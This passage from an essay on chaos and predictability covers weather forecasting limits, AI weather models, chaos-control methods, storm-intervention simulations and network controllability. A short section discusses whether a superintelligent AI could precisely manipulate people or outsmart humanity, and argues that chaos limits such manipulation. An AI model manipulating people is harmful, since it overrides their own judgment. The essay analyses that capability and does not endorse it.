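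AI Impacts, the research group behind Heninger and Johnson's essay, works through an example with an idealised pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the others. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart hit a disk at slightly different points, where the directions the surface faces differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle to at least 2d/R. After the balls travel 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is five times the original distance.

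If the first gap is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it. Nobody can do much better by placing the ball more carefully, because quantum mechanics makes a ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. Even if someone could locate the ball to within the width of a proton, about a hundred thousand times smaller than an atom, the formula gives only seven more bounces.

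The growth rate in these calculations is an average. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) uses Lorenz's 1963 equations to show that some starting states are much more predictable than others. Weather services check how predictable the current weather is by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If the forecasts stay close to one another, the weather is in a predictable phase. Aid agencies now send supplies ahead of a storm when enough of the forecasts agree. A planner could use the same method to judge when to trust its own forecasts, if its model responds to small disturbances as the real system does.

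### A horizon that better measurement cannot extend

In pinball, measuring more precisely always lets us predict a few more bounces, up to the limit set by quantum mechanics. Lorenz argued in 1969 that some fluids are harder to predict, because two nearly identical states become completely different within a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error."

Storms are hard to predict far ahead because forecast errors grow faster at small scales than at large ones. In his 1972 talk "Predictability: Does the Flap of a Butterfly's Wings in Brazil Set Off a Tornado ...", Lorenz said that errors in forecasts of large storm systems double about every three days. Errors in individual clouds double faster, and those in the small eddies beneath the clouds double faster still. These small errors spread to larger scales and spoil the forecast of the storm.

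Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Say its forecasts are good for seven days. Meteorologists buy a bigger computer and halve the width of the boxes, but errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast, so they gain only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again gains 1.75 days. If they go on for ever, the horizon is

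7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 7 × 2 = 14 days.

The standard theory of turbulence gives a similar series. An error spreads from eddies of one size to eddies twice that size in roughly the time the smaller eddies take to turn over. Halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by about 0.63, and 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + … adds up to about 2.7. The largest eddies therefore become unpredictable after a few of their own turnover times, however small the eddy where the error began.

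The series does stop in real air, because viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies. Below that size, errors grow exponentially again and the horizon formula works. But forecasters can't take advantage of this, as Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) show in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*. For an ordinary wind of 10 metres a second, their estimate implies that extending a forecast by one turnover of the largest eddies would require a starting error about 10^13,700 times smaller than the motion of the smallest eddies. The random jostling of molecules is far larger than that. In a simplified model of turbulence, they gave two simulations identical starting states but different random jostling, and the difference still spread to the largest scales.

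The researchers also tested a single disturbance smaller than the smallest eddies, representing the flap of a butterfly's wings. Viscosity shrank it by several orders of magnitude before it began to grow, and could make it indistinguishable from the random jostling of molecules. A planner who made a change that small could not tell what it had caused.

Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, looked for the same pattern in an American weather model. They read the data points off a published chart and found that the error growth rate rose steeply as errors shrank. The table compares the prediction horizon from their fitted curve with the horizon if errors doubled every two days.

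| Starting error, as a share of the largest possible error | Horizon if errors double every two days | Horizon from Brisch and Kantz's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 6.6 days | 12.2 days |
| 1/100 | 13.3 days | 15.0 days |
| 1/1,000 | 19.9 days | 15.7 days |
| 1/1,000,000 | 39.9 days | 15.9 days |

Extrapolating the curve to an error of zero is speculative, since the model contains no small eddies. As Lorenz (1975) acknowledged, the general theory guarantees that predictability eventually decays but doesn't give the rate. The rate has to come from observations and simulations, and published estimates of the atmosphere's limit mostly lie between one week and a little over two.

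When Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody knew whether the finite horizon also followed rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the motion of real fluids. Some researchers doubt that the smallest scales matter so much in practice. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms and suggested that errors in the large-scale pattern may often be what limits the forecast. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) goes further and finds that in a two-dimensional fluid, interactions between many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable.

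### Forecasts of a month, made afterwards

The best evidence against a firm two-week limit comes from GraphCast, an AI weather model built by Google DeepMind. It learned from decades of past weather to calculate the atmosphere's state six hours ahead from its current state. Repeating the calculation produces a forecast of any length. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used GraphCast to search for better starting states.

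The researchers began with the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere for a date in 2020, ran GraphCast forward and compared the result with the weather that followed. They then calculated how to adjust each number in the starting state to reduce the error, made the adjustments and repeated the process dozens of times. They fitted the forecast to two days of weather at first, then lengthened the period in steps. For 732 starting times fitted to two weeks of weather, the average error at ten days fell by 86%, and every forecast improved by at least 77%. For 61 starting times fitted to 32 days, the forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns had statistically significant skill for 33 days and useful skill for 27.5.

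These are hindcasts, forecasts of the past made when the outcome is known. To find the starting state for 1 March, Vonich and Hakim needed the weather for all of March. Such a state may be of little use to a forecaster, as Bricmont's toy system shows. Each step in that system drops the first digit of a number and moves the next one up. Someone who records the leading digit at each of thirty steps can afterwards string the digits together into a starting number that would have predicted all of them. Such a number always exists, but before the first step a forecaster knows only the digits that have been measured.

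GraphCast's task was harder than stringing digits together, because its starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the month of weather it had to reproduce. So the result proves that the model can follow the real atmosphere for a month from some starting states. Vonich and Hakim think the simplest explanation is that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable at least a month ahead, and that errors in small eddies affect them only weakly.

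They do not claim to know how to find these states in advance, and two of their results suggest it will be difficult. A forecaster could apply the average of all 732 corrections without knowing the future, but this reduces the error by only 1–2%. The corrections for temperature and wind also change almost completely within a few days, so last week's correction is little help today.

Part of each correction also compensates for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same corrected starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. This test somewhat understates how well the corrections transfer, because Pangu-Weather accepts only half of the adjusted data and works on a finer grid. Still, it is unclear how much of the month-long skill reflects the predictability of the atmosphere and how much is specific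 to GraphCast.

### AI models that miss the butterfly effect

Researchers can test whether a weather model has the butterfly effect by running two forecasts from slightly different starting states, then repeating the test with a difference a thousand times smaller. In a detailed physics-based model, the smaller difference grows very fast at first and closes much of the gap with the larger one. Palmer reports that when Tobias Selz and George Craig tried this with Pangu-Weather in 2023, the smaller difference stayed tiny.

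Newer AI models, designed to produce a realistic range of possible forecasts, have a similar problem. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on a stormy day in June 2021. The forecasts spread apart realistically at scales of thousands of kilometres, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The test covered only one starting date, but its results agree with the earlier work.

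*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both this failure and the models' accuracy to their training data, which record the atmosphere at intervals of space and time too coarse to capture small, fast motions. An AI model can learn how those motions affect the large-scale weather on average without representing them, so it avoids the errors they would feed into the forecast.

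One study trained twelve neural networks of the same design on different portions of the data from a simple system of equations. The system has 8 slow variables, which stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. The network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Its errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system. The network trained on all the data behaved much more like the true system, and tiny errors grew rapidly in it too, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

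Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its four versions advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Forecasts are skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with 1-hour steps, although with the shorter steps the growth of tiny differences is much closer to that in a physics-based model. Some of the drop in skill may occur because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times for each day of the forecast, which gives its errors more chances to accumulate. This version also produces too much variation at the smallest scales, which the researchers treat as a warning sign. The experiment with twelve networks is cleaner evidence because the researchers could compare the networks with equations they knew exactly.

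A second experiment supports the same explanation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained models to run the weather backwards, and one reconstructed the past with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forecasts. In reality this should be practically impossible, because friction destroys information about earlier motion and physics-based equations become unstable when run in reverse. The AI models have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

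This result is a problem for anyone who wants to fix the future with a small change. A model can forecast well because it ignores small disturbances, but it will then be wrong about what a small disturbance does. A planner who used it to look for a gust worth altering would wrongly conclude that hardly any gust mattered. Accuracy scores would not reveal the problem, since ignoring small disturbances improves them.

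### Does chaos limit every intelligence?

Heninger and Johnson argue that even a superintelligence could predict a chaotic system only so far ahead. Every measurement has limited precision, every theory has been tested only within some range, every calculation rounds its numbers, and no system is completely isolated from its surroundings. Heat and quantum effects add uncertainty at the scale of atoms. A superintelligence could reduce some of this uncertainty but not all of it, and the reductions would extend its forecasts only logarithmically. In a chaotic system, the remaining uncertainty grows until it determines what happens at the scale people care about. Past that point, greater intelligence doesn't improve the forecast or any plan that depends on it.

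They apply this to manipulation. To control someone precisely over the long term, an AI would have to predict how that person would respond to whatever it said or showed them. If the person's brain amplifies atomic noise, some of those responses are unpredictable to any observer.

This argument against forecasting exact paths seems right, however intelligent the forecaster is. It rules out one version of the claim about small changes, in which a planner makes one small change to a chaotic system and relies on a precise chain of consequences far beyond the prediction horizon. How far it limits an AI in general depends on whether the systems that matter are chaotic, which Heninger and Johnson admit is hard to establish for messy ones, and on whether a planner needs to predict the exact path at all. AI Impacts itself notes that professional pinball players do well by catching the ball with the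 flippers and aiming it along predictable ramps. A critic replying to *You can't predict a game of pinball* objects that the unpredictability of a table with no player does not limit how skilled a player can be. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity.

### What stays predictable

Nobody can forecast the thirtieth digit in Bricmont's toy system without having measured it, but for almost every starting number, about a tenth of the digits over a long run will be sevens. Weather and climate differ in a similar way. According to AIP, the physicist Klaus Hasselmann showed in 1976 that climate models could be useful even though chaos prevents anyone from forecasting a storm a month ahead. A meteorologist can be confident that July in London will be warmer than January without knowing whether it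 will rain there on a given day next July.

Averages of this kind are predictable because they hardly depend on the starting state, which also makes them hard to change. Changing one digit of the toy system's starting number alters a single later result and leaves the share of sevens the same. To change the average, a planner has to change the rule or keep pushing in one direction, as people do to the climate by continuing to add carbon dioxide to the air.

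Some averages are less dependable. In the 1950s, researchers imitated the atmosphere with fluid in a rotating pan. After someone stirred the fluid, its flow could settle into any of two or three lasting patterns, and the researchers could not tell in advance which. Each pattern has its own averages, so a forecaster needs to know the pattern to predict them. Heninger and Johnson call such systems multistable. Multistable systems are more promising for a planner than systems whose averages keep drifting, because a small push at the right moment might select a pattern that then persists, as with the ball on the ridge.

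### Brains and societies

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments that found chaos in parts of nervous systems. When researchers flash a light at a retina fewer than nine times a second, it responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, the pattern repeats only every second flash, and above twelve, every fourth. Above fifteen, the response is chaotic. This repeated doubling is a well-known route into chaos, so it is stronger evidence of chaos than irregularity alone. In rabbits, the part of the brain that handles smells is chaotic at rest and becomes periodic when the animal recognises a smell.

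The evidence that whole brains are chaotic is mixed. Electrical recordings during epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, and an observer loses one bit of information about the brain's state every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, someone who knew the state to one part in a million, or about 20 bits, would know nothing useful after six to ten seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos, because certain kinds of random noise look the same.

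We also don't know whether the amplification continues all the way from atoms to behaviour. If the brain averages out the noise somewhere in between, the important uncertainty comes from outside, where another person or an AI might measure or even create it. Some parts of the nervous system are clearly steady. The 40,000 neurons that control a heart can keep it beating for a decade or more after a transplant, according to Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014).

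Even if the brain's electrical state can be predicted only seconds ahead, a person's behaviour may be predictable much further ahead. A colleague who knows nothing about neurons can predict that an office worker will turn up on Monday, because habits, contracts and alarm clocks pull behaviour back on course after most disturbances. The colleague is less able to predict the exact wording of a remark or the choice between two equally attractive options, and some of the small changes people imagine depend on details like these.

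There is little evidence about chaos in societies. AI Impacts, which says it has little expertise here, cites chaotic flow in road traffic and disputed signs of chaos in financial markets. Traders would also tend to erase any usable pattern in the markets by betting on it.

Lorenz showed that his simulated weather was chaotic by running it twice with slightly different starting values, but nobody can rerun a country's history with one letter delayed. The historical record is also short, a society has an enormous number of variables, and its rules change as people pass laws and invent things. This makes it very hard to tell chaos from noise or from causes that nobody recorded. Any of the three could explain why the accuracy of Tetlock's experts faded at around five years.

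Nobody can put numbers into the horizon formula for a society. There is no accepted value of λ for French politics, for example, and it isn't clear what we would measure to get the starting error. People who say that chaos makes history unpredictable after some number of years are applying a result from meteorology without the measurements that support it. People who expect a superintelligence to calculate history are assuming that societies aren't chaotic in the ways that matter, which no one has shown either.

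Even a society that was not itself chaotic would be affected by chaotic systems such as the weather. For example, rain in a few towns could keep enough voters at home to decide a close election. Three months earlier, a forecaster could do little better than quote the usual odds of rain in those towns, however well they understood the voters.

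## Can a chaotic system be steered with small pushes?

The sensitivity that ruins long forecasts could also let a planner make large changes with small pushes. John von Neumann, whose group ran the first computer weather forecasts, hoped for this. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who recalled hearing him speak at Princeton around 1950, summed up the plan as "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* points out that this is Dyson's description of the idea, not a direct quotation. But according to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?*, von Neumann himself listed weather control as a possible result of the research when he applied for funding for those first forecasts.

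Von Neumann had no general method for controlling an unstable process. Four decades later, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke supplied one in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). *The Control of Dynamical Systems* describes their work as very much in his spirit.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

The logistic map is a simple system on which to see how the method works. It turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next by the rule

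x → r x(1 − x).

Biologists have used the logistic map as a crude model of an animal population, where x is the population as a share of its maximum and r is a growth rate. At r = 3.9 the sequence of numbers is chaotic. A sequence that starts exactly at the fixed point, about 0.7436, stays there. But the fixed point is unstable. If a sequence starts slightly away from it, each new number is at first on the opposite side of the fixed point and about 1.9 times as far away as the one before.

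Suppose a controller wants to keep x at the fixed point and can make only small adjustments to r. If the current deviation is d and the adjustment is Δr, the next deviation is approximately

−1.9d + 0.1907Δr.

The first term is the natural growth of the error. The second is the effect of the push, where 0.1907 is the value of x(1 − x) at the fixed point. The two cancel when the controller sets Δr to (1.9/0.1907)d, or about 9.97 times the current deviation.

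For example, say x is 0.7466, which is 0.0030 too high. If the controller does nothing, the next number is 0.0058 too low, the one after is 0.0108 too high, and after six steps the error is more than 0.12. If the controller instead raises r to 3.93 for one step, the next number is only 0.00008 too low. A second, much smaller adjustment brings the error below one ten-millionth.

If the controller can change r by at most 0.05, it can cancel a deviation of at most 0.05/9.97, or about 0.005. When the deviation is larger, the controller leaves r unchanged and waits. A chaotic sequence moves through its whole range, so it eventually comes close enough. If the numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one step in a hundred would land in the right band. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, explain the method with a slightly lower value of r and show that the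 average wait is inversely proportional to the largest adjustment allowed, so halving that limit roughly doubles the wait.

Once the controller has caught the sequence, its adjustments shrink almost to nothing, but it must keep making them. If it stops when the error is one millionth, the error grows to a tenth in about 18 steps, because it multiplies by 1.9 at each step and 1.9¹⁸ is about 100,000.

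A single push could keep x within a tenth of the fixed point for 1,000 steps only if it placed x there to about 280 decimal places and nothing disturbed it afterwards. A controller that corrects at every step can work with measurements accurate to 0.001. A measurement error of that size leaves x off by about 0.0019, which the next adjustment can easily cancel. But the corrections have to be frequent. If the controller could measure and adjust only at every fifth step, that 0.0019 would grow to about 0.025 before the next adjustment, five times the largest error the controller can correct.

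When Ott and his co-authors added random disturbances to a simulation of a similar system, the controller kept it near the fixed point, but occasionally a large disturbance knocked it away. The system then behaved chaotically, and the controller had to wait for it to come back. In an encyclopedia article also called *Controlling Chaos*, Ott (2006) notes that the pushes needed to hold the system get smaller as the disturbances and the controller's errors get smaller.

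This gets around the difficulty of predicting sensitive systems. The controller never forecasts more than one step ahead, so it doesn't matter that the fiftieth step is unpredictable. Chaos even helps, because a chaotic system contains infinitely many unstable cycles, and a controller can hold the system in one of them and later switch to another. By contrast, Ott and colleagues point out that small adjustments to a steady system change its behaviour only slightly.

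Small pushes can hold a chaotic system only in patterns that it already follows briefly on its own. They can hold the logistic map at 0.7436 or in a cycle between two values, but not at 0.6. Holding it there would require cutting r from 3.9 to 2.5, a large change that removes the chaos. If societies behave like this at all, a planner using the same method could select among a society's existing patterns but could not create new ones.

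The method doesn't require equations for the system, because the controller can find the unstable cycles and the effect of a push from recordings of the system's behavior. Researchers have used this method or similar ones to control a vibrating metal ribbon, lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue. Most of these are small laboratory systems. When Boccaletti and colleagues reviewed the field in 2000, they considered it an open question whether anyone could control patterns in systems spread out over space, such as turbulent fluids.

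### Aiming for a chosen state

Waiting for the system to come close to the target is practical only when its chaotic motion fills few dimensions. Macau and Grebogi (2008), in a handbook chapter titled *Controlling Chaos*, give the typical wait as about (1/ε)^D steps, where ε is the width of the target region and D is roughly the number of dimensions that the motion fills near the target. With ε = 0.01, the wait is about a hundred steps when D is 1 and ten billion when D is 5.

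Targeting, a technique that researchers developed from 1990 onwards, avoids the wait by using chaos to carry the system to the target. The planner first calculates which states a small push could produce at the next step and how those states spread over the following steps. The planner also works backwards from the target to find the earlier states that lead to it. Where the two sets overlap, there is a route from the present state to the target, and the planner can calculate which push starts the system along it. The time needed to reach the target grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

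Suppose x is now 0.3 in the logistic map with r = 3.9. If nobody intervenes, x will be about 0.579 after eight steps. If the planner lowers r to 3.8893 for the first step only, a change of less than 0.3%, x will be 0.7438 after eight steps. That is close enough to the fixed point for the controller from the earlier example to take over.

So a single small push can bring about a chosen state at a chosen time. But the planner must know the starting number to within about 0.00004, because the eight steps magnify an error in it more than a hundredfold. And if no controller takes over, the sequence leaves the chosen state within about ten steps.

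Targeting can save an enormous amount of time. *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) reports a system that would normally take 10¹⁰ units of time to come near the target, but took about 10 with targeting. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) first demonstrated targeting in the laboratory, in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*.

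The best example outside a laboratory is a spacecraft. In 1982 NASA scientists wanted to send a probe to the comet Giacobini-Zinner, which was due in 1985. Launching a new one would have been expensive, but an old probe was still in space with a little fuel left. The combined gravity of the Earth and the Moon made its path chaotic, so small burns could greatly change where it went. The planners found a complicated route that ended with a close pass of the Moon, which flung the probe out of the Earth–Moon system towards the comet. Ott writes that the mission depended on this chaos. According to David Darling, the planners worked largely by trial and error. NASA later used the more systematic mathematics for Genesis, a mission to collect particles from the solar wind.

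Spaceflight suits this kind of planning unusually well, for reasons that don't apply to a country or a storm. The law of gravity is known very precisely, only a few bodies matter, hardly anything else disturbs the probe, and ground controllers can track it and order another burn if it strays.

Macau and Grebogi also describe systems that are chaotic only for a while and then settle into one of several lasting states. A push during the chaotic period can determine which state the system settles into, and it then stays there without further pushes. This is the mathematical version of the ball on the ridge, and the best case for a one-off change.

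### The "perfect model" problem

People tried to weaken real storms long before they had a theory of how to do it. In September 1961, an aircraft dropped silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Tropical Cyclone Esther, and a second aircraft measured less kinetic energy there afterwards. The American government followed with Project Stormfury, which ran for about two decades and never confirmed a reliable effect. Such an effect is hard to confirm because, as ThatsMaths notes, after someone disturbs the weather we can never know how it would have developed otherwise.

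Most later work has used simulations because a simulation can be run twice. In 2002, the meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed controlling the weather of the whole planet, an idea he had in 1977 as a graduate student learning about chaos, according to Time. Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner summarise the proposal as a series of small, precisely calculated disturbances, so it was a plan for repeated correction from the start. Hoffman's group then worked on hurricanes. According to Discover's *Harnessing the Weather*, they steered Iniki away from land and weakened Andrew in simulations, with changes in wind and air temperature changes of no more than 3 to 5 degrees.

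A few degrees is a small change at any one place, but warming or cooling a whole storm by that much takes a lot of energy. Warming all the air above a square 500 kilometres wide by a single degree takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ joules, roughly the energy the whole world uses in a day and a half.

Researchers usually test small pushes by simulating a storm and treating the result as what would really have happened. They then search for a change to the starting state that produces a better result in the same simulation. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) calls these "perfect model" experiments and objects that they assume infinite predictability. Researchers running them know the exact starting state and everything that follows from it, even beyond the time when forecasts of a real storm become useless. They can therefore find a tiny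 push that works through a long chain of growing changes, which depends on the exact details of the simulated storm. Those details would be slightly different in the real atmosphere, so the same push would have a different effect.

In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design*, Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues (2025) simulated an hour of rain from a single cloud on a grid of 40 by 97 cells. A search program could change the wind once, in one cell at the start, and it reran the same hour up to 300 times to find the change that reduced the rain most. A planner could not rerun real weather, and would have to trust that the real cloud would behave like the simulated one.

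Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun designed a fairer test in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (2022). One simulation stands in for nature, and the controller receives only imperfect measurements of it. The controller uses these to estimate the current state, make forecasts and choose a push, which the researchers then add to the simulated nature. The predictability horizon therefore limits the controller just as it limits a forecaster.

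Researchers tested small pushes on Lorenz's 1963 equations, whose solutions circle one point for a while, then switch erratically to circling another. The two sets of loops look like a butterfly's wings, and the researchers wanted to keep the system on one wing. Every eight steps, the controller checked three forecasts from slightly different starting states. If any forecast switched wings, the controller applied a tiny push, calculated by comparing the best forecast with the worst. This kept the system on the chosen wing at least 80% of the time.

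Miyoshi and Sun told Physics World that they hope to "control the weather within its natural variability", for example by moving rain to a place where it does less damage. This is consistent with the limits of small pushes, which can only select among things the system already does.

Later studies used toy systems that were harder to control. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, avoided extreme events in a larger system even though their controller had only partial, imperfect observations of it. Liu, Huang and Lall (2025), in *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, added seasons and random noise to a three-variable atmosphere. Their controller intervenes only when errors are about to grow unusually fast or the system is likely to enter a dangerous state. This is close to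 von Neumann's idea of forecasting the stable periods and controlling the unstable ones.

### A cyclone under hourly correction

Sawada's team ran the fairer test on a realistic weather model instead of toy equations. They simulated an idealised cyclone in an area 2,000 kilometres wide and made 101 versions of the starting state, which differed slightly in moisture. One version stood in for the real atmosphere. The other 100 formed the controller's ensemble, a set of forecasts used to estimate the state of the storm and the uncertainty of that estimate. The controller received new measurements every hour and, for the final 72 hours, also made hourly corrections.

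The researchers chose each correction by repurposing a standard procedure that weather services use to adjust a model's current state to agree with the latest observations. They gave it an invented observation from one hour in the future, in which the pressure at the storm's centre was 960 hectopascals. The actual pressure was about 955 when the corrections began, and higher pressure means a weaker storm. The procedure calculated how the present state would have to differ for the invented observation to come true, and the researchers used that difference as the correction.

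Without restrictions, the procedure changes every variable at every location. The researchers therefore let the controller only remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 kilometres of the eye. A setting called λ excluded places where the desired change was small compared with the controller's uncertainty. Raising λ from 0 to 1 narrowed the controller's options from every place to the single most promising one.

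| Setting of λ | Places changed | Did the storm weaken? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all those allowed | yes |
| 0.5 and 0.8 | fewer | yes, starting in the first 24 hours |
| 0.9 and 0.925 | small areas | yes, but more slowly |
| 0.95 | the sparsest setting tried | no |

The most effective places were about 250 kilometres from the centre. Drier air there supplied less moisture to the tall thunderstorms around the eye, so they released less heat and the winds dropped. This mechanism had not been programmed into the controller.

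At the sparser settings that worked, the area changed in any one hour could be less than 1,000 square kilometres, or about 40 of the roughly 31,000 grid squares the controller had to choose from. An earlier study concluded that weakening cyclones by cooling the sea would require an area about a hundred times larger.

Making this change would take a lot of effort. The controller removed about 0.5 grams of water vapour from each kilogram of air near the surface, comparable to cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%. Over a full 1,000 square kilometres, that is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water vapour an hour. Sawada and colleagues mention that chemical films on water have cut evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but somebody would have to spread them in a cyclone, at a new location every hour. They say they are not proposing a practical method.

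I would expect a real controller to do worse than this one for other reasons too.

The study assumed measurements of wind, humidity and temperature every ten kilometres and every hour, with a wind error of only 0.1 metres a second. No observing network covers a real cyclone so well. The study also followed only one storm, so it gives no success rate. Most importantly, the simulated nature and the controller's forecasts used the same weather model. The controller no longer knew the storm's exact state, but its physics was still exactly right, so the test removed only half of the "perfect model" problem. Sharing a model can matter a lot, as it did in the GraphCast hindcasts, where the corrected starting states helped a different model much less.

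It is also unclear how much chaos contributed to the result. The controller looked only one hour ahead, which leaves a small disturbance little time to grow. Much of the weakening may have come directly from 72 pushes in a helpful direction.

### Searching AI weather models for a push

AI weather models make the search for a push much faster because they produce a forecast in seconds. In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) used GenCast, an AI model that starts from random noise and refines it in stages into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. At each stage they nudged the result towards states that would lead to less rain in a chosen area 12 hours later. Their intervention was the difference between the resulting state and the ordinary forecast, a one-off change to temperature and wind. They left humidity alone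 because the sea constantly replaces moisture in the air above it, which also counts against the cyclone controller's method.

They tested the technique on all 219 events in 2022 that met their threshold for extreme rain. It reduced the forecast rain in the target area by an average of 31% to 85%, depending on the strength of the nudging. In the examples they examined, much of the rain moved to neighbouring areas, so protecting one town might flood another nearby.

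For comparison, they used a method that other researchers had designed to make weather models produce wrong forecasts. It reduced the forecast rain even more, by 95%. But in some cases the rain vanished without any effect on the surrounding area, and the largest changes were high in the atmosphere, where they should have little influence on this kind of rain. The method had exploited flaws in GenCast rather than found a way to stop rain.

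Any AI that searches its own model of the world for a small change with a large effect may find one that appears to work only because the model is wrong. The more possibilities it tries, the more likely this becomes. A good forecasting record offers little protection, since AI weather models can forecast accurately while misjudging the effects of small disturbances.

One safeguard is to test the change in a different model. When Ueyama and his co-authors put their interventions into GraphCast, the rain decreased in their examples from India and Brazil, but it only partly decreased in one from Japan. But GraphCast learned from similar data and may share some of GenCast's mistakes. They have not yet tried a physics-based model, and they warn that the disturbances might quickly die away in one.

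The one-off changes in these weather studies affect rain an hour or half a day later. To hold a chaotic system in a chosen state for longer, researchers have had to keep measuring and pushing it. A planner using this method could not stop after one change, because the errors would immediately start to grow again.

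## How many variables must be controlled in a network or a society?

The chaotic systems that researchers control best with small pushes have only a few variables, so the controller can act directly on most of the ones that matter. A society consists of millions of people who influence one another, and a planner could act directly on only a small share of them. For networks with simple, known rules, control theory gives an exact test of whether acting on a small share is enough to control the whole network.

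### Kalman's condition

Suppose each node in a network has a value, such as how strongly a person supports a proposal, and each link carries influence from one node to another. In a linear network, the influences on a node add up, and doubling a push doubles its effect. Write x for the values of all N nodes, A for the strengths of the links, u for the planner's signals and B for the nodes that receive them. The values then change at the rate

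dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

In the 1960s Rudolf Kalman proved that such a system is controllable exactly when

rank [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B] = N.

B describes what the signals change directly, AB describes what they change after passing along one link, A²B after two links, and so on. The rank is the number of independent directions in which these effects can move the network. If the rank equals N, the planner can reach any state by combining signals sent at different times, but if it is lower, some states can't be reached with signals of any strength.

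In a chain of four nodes where each node influences the next, a signal sent to the first node reaches the others in turn. This gives four independent directions, so one signal is enough to control the whole chain.

Now let node 1 be a hub that influences the other three directly. A signal to the hub changes the hub, then all three spokes in fixed proportion, and goes no further, so the rank is only two. The planner can raise all the spokes or lower them all, but can't raise one and lower another. To control every spoke independently, the planner must also send separate signals to two of them, which makes three signals including the hub's.

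### Counting driver nodes

In a large network, nobody could find the fewest signals needed to control it by trying every combination of nodes, because even fifty nodes have more than a quadrillion combinations. Kalman's test also requires the strength of every link. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) presents a much faster method that needs only a map of which links exist. Its answer holds for almost all link strengths, except those that happen to cancel.

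The method picks as many links as possible, subject to the rule that no two of them start at the same node or end at the same node. If one of these links points at a node, the rest of the network can steer that node. The remaining nodes are "driver nodes", and each needs its own signal from outside. With M links picked, the smallest possible number of driver nodes is

N_D = max(N − M, 1).

In the chain, all three links qualify, so N_D is 4 − 3 = 1. In the hub network, all three links start at the same node, so only one qualifies and N_D is 4 − 1 = 3.

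Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks, including these:

| Network | Nodes | Share that are driver nodes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a manufacturing company | 77 | 1.3% | 1 |
| People in a consulting company | 46 | 4.3% | 2 |
| Trust among users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 4.5% | 3,700 |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 13.4% | 9 |
| Mobile phone contacts | 36,595 | 20.4% | 7,500 |
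| Emails | 3,188 | 42.6% | 1,400 |
| Votes among Wikipedia users | 7,115 | 66.6% | 4,700 |
| Ownership among US companies | 7,253 | 82.0% | 5,900 |
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% | 4,300 |

The researchers had expected social networks to need many driver nodes, because people seem to resist control. Instead, several had some of the lowest shares of driver nodes, which suggested that a few individuals could in principle control everyone else. But the lowest shares come from workplaces with fewer than a hundred people and many links between them, such as the manufacturing company, which has about 29 links per person. Among the larger social networks, the share ranges from under 5% to two-thirds.

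Driver nodes also tend not to be hubs, the nodes with the most connections. A hub influences all its neighbours at once, so it is a poor way to control them separately. To control such a network fully, a planner would have to send separate instructions to many little-known people, and reaching the famous ones would help less than one might expect.

### When every node also influences itself

These figures assume that a node's value never changes until another node or the planner changes it, unless the map shows a link from the node to itself. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, object that real nodes rarely behave this way. A neuron's activity returns to its usual level when nothing stimulates it, and molecules in a cell break down. A person's enthusiasm may also fade without anyone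 arguing against it.

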